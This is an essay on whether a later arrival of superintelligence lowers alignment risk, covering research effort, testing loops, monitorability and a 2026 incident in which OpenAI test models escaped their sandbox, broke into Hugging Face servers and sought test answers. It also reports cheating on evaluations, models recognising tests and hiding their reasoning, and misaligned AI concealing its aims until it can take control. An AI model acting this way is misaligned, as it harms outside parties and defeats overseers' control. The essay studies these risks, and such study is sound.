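Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and divides this range into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment, including training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it to follow a written set of principles. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than humans or instil values in it, so nobody should build one.

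Almost all the benefit of added research time comes from the intermediate scenario, and Anthropic likewise expects its safety research to have the most effect there. In the optimistic scenario, E(t) has already passed D, so waiting adds nothing. In the pessimistic scenario, E(t) never reaches D, so a delay only postpones the catastrophe. The intermediate scenario covers a wide range of difficulty. At its easier end, developers might succeed by repeatedly improving their current training methods. At the harder end, the most promising approach might be learning to interpret a model's internal workings.

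Anthropic also describes a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right response could be to concentrate on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. Here D is finite but far beyond what researchers could do by the expected arrival date. A few more years would hardly help, but a halt of several decades might.

Nobody can easily tell which scenario is real. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Good behaviour in current models is therefore evidence for the optimistic scenario only to the extent that the pessimistic one would have produced worse behaviour by now.

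If alignment might be impossible, the benefit of delay shrinks in proportion. In reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt said that if a problem has probability p of being solvable, working on it is worth p times what it would be worth if the problem were certainly solvable. If the first invented case includes a 20% chance of impossibility, doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years lowers the risk from 80% to 74%, a drop of six points instead of seven and a half. Even a substantial chance that Yampolskiy is right only slightly weakens the case for delay, unless that chance is close to 100%.

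Chris Olah's scale of alignment difficulty, which includes a mark for impossible, comes with curves showing how different groups distribute their beliefs about it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reports that Anthropic's curve has its main peak between the marks for steam engines and Apollo, and a smaller one around impossible. This is closer to the first invented case than to the second. Most of the probability is on alignment being about as hard as problems people have already solved with enough work, but some is on it being impossible, in which case no date would help.

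Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he holds roughly this view. He thinks that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than making steam engines safe, and he expects them to succeed. He considers it very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

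His reason for taking the harder possibilities seriously is that developers had not yet faced the hard parts. When he wrote, in November 2025, people could still check what models were doing by reading through their work. They won't be able to do that once a system's work is too complex for them to understand. In early 2024 he had also estimated the chance that each of three ways of acquiring bad goals would prove catastrophic:

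- 5–10% for training on text alone, which he has since lowered to 1–5%
- 10–15% for later training that brings out a misaligned character the model has learned to imitate
- 20–25% for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, which reward a system for gaining resources and power

The risk he lowered was already the one that worried him least. He still worries most about long tasks, and in late 2025 there had been little training on them to learn from. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, makes the same point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, where he says alignment is still "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. The article also reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than researchers had feared. Together these judgments make the easy values of D more likely without making the hard ones much less likely.

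*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is more hopeful about the hard parts. Alignment would be impossible in practice if current methods failed on a much smarter system and people weren't clever enough to invent better ones. But the post argues that a motive can last even if its owner understands it. Many people know which hormones make them love their children and don't want to stop loving them. Google keeps very clever engineers working by offering money, interesting problems and a comfortable office. Similarly, a system smart enough to understand its own goals completely might be content to keep them. The post admits that finding this plausible is a vast and dangerous distance from having tested it on a superintelligence.

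Because this post places D within reach, it expects the date to make a large difference. It says humanity is "a lot more doomed" if superintelligence is two years away and nobody pauses. It says things might turn out all right if there are ten years left, the field grows dramatically faster, and the problem is much closer in difficulty to steam engines than to Apollo.

### A textbook from the future

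Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the field, but he doesn't think alignment is impossible. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers he published in 2022, he imagines that people get a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He writes that they could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with an episode from the history of neural networks. Each artificial neuron applies a function to its input. For decades, most researchers used S-shaped functions called sigmoids, which are complicated and pass training signals poorly through a network with many layers. The function max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, works much better. It takes a minute to learn, but researchers took decades to discover it, test it and adopt it widely.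 Yudkowsky fears that the first superintelligence will depend on alignment methods that, like sigmoids, are complicated and work poorly.

The textbook shows that difficulty depends on what people already know. Building the same superintelligence takes six months for someone who has the book and perhaps a century for someone who doesn't. Most of D is the effort of finding out what works, and each discovery leaves less to find. The risk at a given date therefore depends on how much of the job is left, even though "alignment is as hard as it is" may be true of the job as a whole.

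The missing knowledge can also come from outside the field. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* counts several hundred researcher-years of work on why neural networks learn as well as they do, because alignment researchers rely on it. So E(t) can grow even in years when few people call themselves alignment researchers, as long as someone is doing work that alignment research can use.

Yudkowsky's remark is nevertheless weak support for a short delay. He says that scientists could solve alignment if they had a century and could retry as often as they liked. He adds that having to succeed on the first critical try would make the problem extremely threatening even with no time limit. Someone with his views could expect the risk r(t) to be nearly as high in 2035 as in 2028 and to fall only much later.

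### Time that nobody uses

In the model, the calendar has no effect of its own. If f is the probability density of D, the risk changes at the rate

dr/dt = −f(E(t)) × E′(t)

where E′(t) is the amount of work done per year. A later date leaves the risk unchanged if f is zero at the current level of effort, because D has no chance of lying there. It also leaves the risk unchanged if E′(t) is zero, because nobody is doing any useful work.

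The ten-year stall in AI progress shows how much depends on the second factor. Suppose, in the first invented case, that the stall begins when 100 researchers have together done 1,000 researcher-years of work. If they all keep working at the same rate, the risk falls from 75% to 67.5% by the end of the stall. If half of them leave at once, it falls to about 70.6%. If they all leave because AI no longer seems urgent, it stays at 75%. People who say that a stall changes nothing would be right about that last case, but only because the research stopped, not because of anything about minds or training methods.

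*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that alignment researchers have now put in as much work as rocket engineers had by some point between 1945 and 1954. In 1954, it says, most informed observers would have expected a crewed moon landing to be decades or generations away. The United States managed it 15 years later because the government paid for an enormous increase in effort. The difficulty of reaching the moon hadn't changed, and those 15 years would have achieved far less with the 1954 budget.

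Some pessimists expect that even a well-funded and well-staffed field would struggle to turn extra years into useful results, because alignment is so hard and researchers get little reliable feedback on which ideas would work on a superintelligence. If they're right, hiring more researchers would barely increase E(t) in the model.

The company that builds superintelligence can also fail to spend the time it has on alignment. Suppose alignment is fairly easy, and the leading company knows how to do it but needs six months. It may still skip the work if it fears that a competitor will get there first, or if its chief executive wants the power that superintelligence would bring. Postponing the whole race by two years doesn't help if every company is just as hurried when the two years are over. In that case, r(t) is high and flat even though D is small.

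People who believe that r(t) falls ask those who expect alignment to be easy whether they would be as confident if superintelligence were certain to arrive in less than two years, and they expect most to say no. "Easy" usually means that researchers will succeed with techniques they are already developing, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, along with some basic tools for looking inside a model. Those techniques still need work, so an optimist who becomes less confident on hearing the date is admitting a real chance that D is more work than two years would allow but no more than a longer period would allow.

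An optimist who thinks existing methods are enough can consistently answer yes, and so can a company that has a working method and intends to use it. The question also doesn't isolate the effect of research time. News that superintelligence will arrive within two years would suggest that AI is improving very quickly and that takeoff may be fast, and an optimist could lose confidence for those reasons alone. To isolate research time, the question would have to be about the same system, with the same takeoff, arriving in two years or in ten.

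## Learning from failures in weaker systems

Developers also learn about alignment by building AI systems and seeing what goes wrong. When they find a fault in a model's behaviour, they look for the cause, change the training, and check whether the next model still has the fault. Suppose a model tells users that it ran a calculation it never ran. Its developers might discover that the graders used in training gave credit for confident reports without checking them. They could then change the grading, train a new model and test it on the same tasks. If superintelligence arrives later, developers may be able to repeat this process more times before they face a system whose mistakes they can't undo.

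### Loops instead of years

The number of completed loops matters here, and elapsed time is only a rough guide to it. A company that trains a new model every four months for three years trains nine models, as many as a company that trains one a year for nine years. If each loop removes the same share of the faults, superintelligence is no more dangerous after three years at the first company than after nine at the second.

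Faster releases can also leave too little time to study each model. Suppose developers need five months to find a fault, trace its cause and work out a fix, and can only apply the fix when they start training a new model. If they start one every six months, each fix goes into the next model, and they complete four loops in two years. If they start one every four months, the next model is already in training when the fix is ready, so the fix goes into the model after that. Each loop then takes eight months, and they complete only three in two years, despite training more models.

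Real developers can partly get round this by retraining an existing model instead of waiting for a new one, and by having different teams study different faults at once. But a tight schedule also encourages shallow repairs. Adding examples of correct behaviour to the training data might take days, while finding out why training produced the fault might take months. A model repaired only with examples may go wrong again in a situation they didn't cover.

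Developers also learn less from a loop when the next model is very different from the last. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, a fix that worked once will probably work again. After a large jump in capability, developers may face several new faults at once, with methods tested only on a much weaker system. If superintelligence arrived in 2045 after a sudden jump, developers might have completed dozens of loops on weak models but almost none on models close to the dangerous level.

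### Faults that developers can see

The loop works best when a fault is easy to recognise. One example is the universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, search for one in new models. The search took minutes on one generation of models and several hours on a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is a fairly demanding measure, because a developer would gain little by blocking only known jailbreaks if testers could quickly find another.

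The testers still got past the safeguards of every system, and the level of protection varied between companies. The improvement shows that developers can make a visible fault much rarer from one generation to the next. It doesn't show that the models' own goals have improved, because developers build these safeguards to stop people from misusing a model.

Cheating is closer to misalignment. A model cheats when it completes a task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its surroundings instead of doing what the testers intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating has persisted even though developers have known about it for years. Training may encourage it, because if a grader checks only the result, a model that cheats successfully earns the same reward as one that does the work.

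Even a plain fault can take a while to repair. In August 2026, AISI reported an incident in its own cyber testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI needed until about the start of October to make its systems secure enough to resume most of its testing. The repair didn't require training a new model.

A better score doesn't always mean a better model. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the model scored a suspicious 0%. The team then edited its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works, by subtracting a pattern that represented awareness of being tested. The score rose to 8%. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes the case in a review of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Interpretability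 is the study of what happens inside a model.

Suppose an earlier model had scored 10% without recognising the test. The developers would have recorded a fall to zero, when the real fall might have been only to 8%. The 8% is uncertain, because changing a model's activations can disturb its behaviour in other ways. But it is a good reason to doubt that the newer model would have behaved as well outside the test as its original score of zero suggested.

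*Balancing Rigor and Utility* also criticises the Google DeepMind approach for not explaining how researchers would notice that a test had stopped tracking what they care about. Repeatedly adjusting the training until a test comes out well can make this problem worse, because developers will keep any change that improves the score, including one that only makes the fault harder to detect.

In an invented example, tests catch the misalignment in 60 of every 100 trained models and miss it in 10, and the other 30 models are sound. A developer who trains once and uses the result has a 70% risk of using a misaligned model. A developer who retrains until a model passes the tests needs two and a half training runs on average and lowers the risk to 25%, because 10 of every 40 models that pass are misaligned. More years of the same testing would leave the risk at 25%. A test that also caught half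 of the 10 missed cases would lower it to about 14%.

### Problems that don't show

John Wentworth, who thinks timelines shouldn't usually change what researchers work on, also doubts that trial and error will do much for alignment. He thinks the hard parts are those where it isn't obvious that anything is wrong, whether takeoff is slow or fast. He compares them to a fault in some portable air conditioners, which blow air out of the house and so pull hot air in at its far corners. An owner who feels the cool air in front of the machine and never thinks to check the other rooms won't discover the fault, even after another year of use.

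A reader objected that problems aren't simply obvious or hidden. Some might escape notice during weeks of determined testing but come to light after months or years. Wentworth replied with a toy model that allows for this. A group of people can eventually find 80% of a system's problems, but will never find the other 20%, because they don't have the background to ask the right questions. They find half of the 80% in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the four weeks after that, and so on. After T weeks, the share of all problems they haven't found is

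20% + 80% / (T + 1)

This comes to about 21% after two years, and another eight years hardly change it.

The reader answered that the model assumes disaster from the start. If there is certainly a fatal problem that nobody will ever find, extra time can't help. But people should give some probability to there being no such problem, in which case extra time may let them find the last of the fatal ones.

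Putting numbers on the reader's point shows that it makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that at least one fatal problem cannot be found by testing. Otherwise, the system has either 10 or 100 fatal problems, people find each at the rate in Wentworth's model, and missing even one causes misalignment.

| Time spent testing | Problems not found, in Wentworth's model | Risk with 10 findable fatal problems | Risk with 100 findable fatal problems |
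|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 23% | 66% | 99% |
| Two years | 21% | 55% | 81% |
| Ten years | 20% | 51% | 59% |

The share of problems found barely changes after six months, but the risk of misalignment can keep falling for years, because a single missed problem is enough to cause it. If there are 100 fatal problems and testers have found 99% of them, they have probably still missed one.

Wentworth replied that it would take a miracle for every fatal problem to be within reach of trial and error. He would therefore raise the 50% to nearly 100%, which would remove almost all the benefit of longer testing. The disagreement is mostly about that probability, and success with visible faults can't settle it.

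He still believes that people could develop mathematical tools for looking inside a system and finding every problem, and that extra years would help them do it. But he doesn't think they need stronger AI models to experiment on during those years. Other systems that pursue goals already exist, and he expects studying them to be about as useful for developing the theory.

Other people in the discussion expected stronger models to help more than that. Researchers could use them to test alignment proposals and to demonstrate problems convincingly enough that leading AI researchers start working on safety. Wentworth accepts this only for problems that people can see.

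However, the problems people can see depend on their tools, and some of the newest tools rely on capable models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into text. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must contain much of the activation's information. Because both parts start as copies of the model, a model that is better at using language may also make a better tool.

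Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. Other methods supported the finding. In a separate trial, researchers deliberately made a model misaligned and had AI agents investigate the fault. Agents with the new tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the data that had caused the fault.

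Training rewards these descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true. The trial also used a fault that researchers had planted, which may be easier to find than one nobody expects. Still, researchers can now sometimes detect when a model is aware of being tested, which repeated testing alone could miss. This weakens Wentworth's case against learning from stronger models, but to overturn it, such tools would have to reveal every fatal problem.

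### The first critical try

Some faults may not appear in a weaker system. A cashier who would steal only if the sum were enough to retire on has no reason to steal from a till that holds one day's takings. Similarly, an AI system might have no reason to act against its developers until it could succeed in taking control. Until then, it may never be in a position where such a plan is worth making, so even a perfect tool for reading its activations might not find one.

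Developers can fail many times with weaker systems and learn from each failure. But if a system that is able to take control is misaligned, it may take control, and then nobody can correct its training. Yudkowsky calls the first time developers run such a system the "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin* he points out that developers can't let a system do something lethal and then train it not to do it again. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, which may differ in many ways at once.

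Developers could simulate the dangerous situation by giving a system what looks like a way to take control and seeing what it does. The result is only informative if the system can't tell it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's two scores suggest that this is already a problem with current models, and more capable ones will probably be better at noticing.

The dangerous occasion may also not be so different from everything before it. A model that lies to finish an ordinary task may be showing a weaker form of the tendency that would later lead it to seize power, and developers can study that tendency now. If they understand why training produces it, they may be able to remove it well before it becomes dangerous. If this is likely, each additional loop should lower the risk, even though none of them includes the dangerous occasion itself.

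Developers get only one first critical try, whether it comes in 2028 or 2045, but how well earlier systems prepare them for it can vary. If capabilities grow in small steps, which a late arrival date doesn't guarantee, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one. It might even try to take control and fail, which would give developers a nearly complete example of the fault to study. But a patient system would wait until it was likely to succeed, so developers would get this example only if they were lucky enough to have a system that misjudged its chances.

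### Why a few months may be too short

In the July interview, the interviewer asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't finish this work within a month or two by fixing each failure as it came up. He replied that the most important failures may become apparent only when it is too late. A misaligned system that understands its situation well might realise that it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Developers then have no fast and reliable way of learning which errors remain, because they can't run a test for a catastrophic error and see what happens.

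He also expects delays to add up. Getting from today's models to superintelligence might take several changes in the basic design of AI, each involving several training runs and many smaller adjustments. He thinks developers will probably have to stop at several points to reassess, and may have to restart some training runs with a different design.

Safety measures can also take time. Kokotajlo compares them to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. If a safer way of training needs more computing power, the training run may last longer. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the highest possible speed.

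Suppose a company working at full speed could get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 12 months. Along the way, it twice finds a fault serious enough to make it abandon a training run, and each restart adds four months. Safety measures lengthen the original work by a quarter, or three months. The process then takes 23 months instead of 12. A company that is three months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose its lead with the first restart.

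Kokotajlo argues that hard problems usually take longer than three months to solve, and that giving a mind smarter than its makers the same values as theirs is a very hard problem. He thinks it will probably take more than a year. He would expect even a decade to be too short if only humans did the research, but he finds it plausible that a very large number of aligned AI researchers could succeed within a few years.

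Restarts and safety measures are straightforward reasons to want more time. Hidden failures are a weaker reason, because more time will reveal them only if people use it to look in new ways instead of running the same tests for longer. Cryptographers, for example, publish a new algorithm and let experts try to break it for two to five years before anyone relies on it. An AI system is harder to examine than an algorithm because it may behave differently when experts are testing it.

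The extra time also has to come during takeoff, when developers already have very capable systems. A fast takeoff would leave them no more time for these restarts and checks if AGI arrived late than if it arrived early, although they might begin with better methods.

### Whether oversight keeps up

Each loop begins with someone noticing a fault, so it also matters whether faults are becoming easier or harder to notice. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works.

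AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated in May.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI had models solve mathematics problems without written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40. Recent models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning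 shows when researchers instruct them to, though they struggle to do this over very long stretches of text. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Current systems are also still fairly poor at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, according to Rein's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026).

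Anthropic's interpretability team has reached a similar view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read a model's activations directly. Such monitors can already catch some problems that a reader of the written reasoning might miss, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

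Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. This could happen if developers keep removing the faults they can see. The models would behave better on the whole, but a larger share of their remaining faults would be ones developers can't see. A fall in observed faults would then be weak evidence that few remain.

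AISI and Lindsey both connect the loss of monitorability with growing capability, not with the passing of time. Models have become more capable over time, but it doesn't follow that waiting itself makes oversight worse. A superintelligence would be extremely capable whether it arrived in 2028 or 2045, and a later date would give people more time to improve their tools.

Suppose that each year of work on oversight tools halves the share of serious faults that people miss, that each new generation of models doubles it, and that superintelligence is four generations away. If a generation takes six months, superintelligence arrives in two years and the share is four times what it is now. If a generation takes a year, it arrives in four years and the share is the same as now. If a generation takes two years, it arrives in eight years and the share has fallen to a sixteenth of what it is now. Even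 in the first case, where oversight gets steadily worse, people would be right to want a slower pace.

The example assumes that researchers can improve their tools without having stronger models. If they can't develop a good tool until they have the model it is meant for, years spent with weaker models help less.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He writes that recent breakthroughs have given interpretability a real chance of success, but that AI as a whole is further ahead and advancing very quickly. He concludes that interpretability researchers must move fast for their work to mature in time to matter.

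That urgency may also affect which tools they build. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how a model works. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigators now need to explain real cases of misbehaviour. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind. Work that produces results within 18 months is the most useful kind if superintelligence is two years away. But a full understanding is closer to what Wentworth thinks people need to find the problems that don't show. If superintelligence is 20 years away, much of the benefit of the extra time may depend on whether anyone continues that slower work.

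## Warning shots and the time institutions need

A developer can learn from a failure that nobody else hears about, but governments, rival companies and the public depend on warning shots. If superintelligence arrives later, there could be more warning shots and more time to respond to them.

A warning shot protects people only if they act on it. Someone has to notice the failure and explain it correctly. Enough people have to change their minds for lawmakers to write a rule. The rule then has to take effect, and someone needs the staff and legal power to enforce it. Each step takes time, and the process can stop at any of them. Companies can change their own practices faster, but they can also reverse those changes.

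### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

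OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The models first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and one OpenAI team saw signs of this before the end of the month. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed another chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

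Hugging Face detected the break-in first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its models the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

Eight weeks had passed since the first unauthorised internet access, a gap that better monitoring could have shortened. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It has since concluded that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind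 of behaviour.

No law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have covered this incident, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it before the governor signed. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Such a failure becomes a warning shot only if outsiders learn of it, and they learned of this one in July because the models had broken into a company that noticed.

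### Agreeing on the cause

OpenAI published its full explanation on 26 August, five weeks after its announcement. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published an independent investigation the same day.

OpenAI found several causes. In one of the training runs behind the research model, models increasingly cheated in elaborate ways and sometimes earned rewards for it. The test then gave them a reason to keep cheating, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other. The usual safeguards were also missing. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would break into the surrounding systems, and found that ChatGPT's normal setup could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

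Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could reach a service for downloading software. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. A Hugging Face employee who had helped to investigate thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

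These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different rules. If the problem was an insecure test environment, security standards would fix it. If training rewards models for cheating, a more secure environment leaves the cause in place and may not contain the next model. A model that breaks into another company to pass a test is misaligned even if it acts without malice, though the lack of malice can make the incident sound harmless.

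### Five months of responses

OpenAI made the quickest changes. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It moved staff to safety work and delayed its next model, Astra, which it has since released. It now requires monitors whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that played a smaller part in the incident. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

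Politicians also reacted quickly, but mostly with questions and draft legislation. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Baeza Garcia (2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Senators demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*), and in August Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. That month Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, an existing bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Senator Josh Hawley preferred to hold AI developers to product liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). In September OpenAI itself asked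 Congress for mandatory rules, including incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills under consideration in December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

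Even so, opinion in Congress had moved a long way. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June two House members proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. A September Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models but would still have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.

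It is hard to say how much of this shift the Hugging Face incident caused. LaCasse noted in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people who knew about the negotiations over one Senate bill said its main motivation was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined more than a dozen others in asking the Senate for binding standards, in a letter that cited a whole summer of incidents and several whistleblowers. A Transformer poll in December found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, but one poll can't show whether their views changed, or why.

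The White House came closest to making a rule on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

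Ten days later, his AI task force said that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The task force named no penalties for companies that don't comply, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). In December the companies agreed to dates for keeping their September promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

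| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since the first unauthorised internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it | 8 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its explanation | 13 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the voluntary accord | 18 |
| 9 October | The White House demands incident reports but names no penalties | 19 |
| 31 December | Deadline for the six companies to hire auditors | 31 |

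### How long a law takes

Recent AI laws give an idea of how long the later steps take.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Companies must comply from | Months from proposal to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

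The European Commission proposed the AI Act a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and its draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Negotiators added those duties later. Companies with models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models only in August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

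California was much faster, partly because this was its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, the state took 23 months.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. Those audits, the most demanding part of the law, don't start until 2028.

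In July, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. If a legislature took up a new bill in January 2027 and moved at California's pace, companies would have to comply from January 2028. At New York's pace, they would have to comply from November 2028, and at the EU's, from April 2031. Illinois would have time for one round of audits before the end of 2028. If companies automate AI research in 2027, which Kokotajlo now considers slightly more likely than not, Illinois wouldn't have time for any audits before then.

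The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three federal bills, has the same problem. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow a federal agency to limit how fast the companies make their models more capable. But most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, so if Congress passed it after June 2027, they wouldn't start until 2029. The commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt is the main exception and would take effect almost immediately.

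Some of this delay is deliberate, because companies need time to comply and regulators need time to hire. Legislatures can move much faster after a large enough shock. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But lawmakers who hurry may act before anyone has worked out the cause. A law passed by Congress in the week after OpenAI's announcement would have come a month before OpenAI published its explanation.

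A law already in force can also fail to cover the kind of incident it seems meant for. SB 53 had been in effect for more than six months when the models broke into Hugging Face, but according to Booth, the harm was too small for the law to require a report. Lawmakers then have to amend it, which takes more time.

### An agreement between the United States and China

A national law doesn't stop developers in other countries, so some people who want a slowdown hope that the United States and China will agree to slow down together. By December 2026 the two governments were talking but had published no specific terms. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If both sides use the channel, each could learn of the other's failures sooner.

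Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

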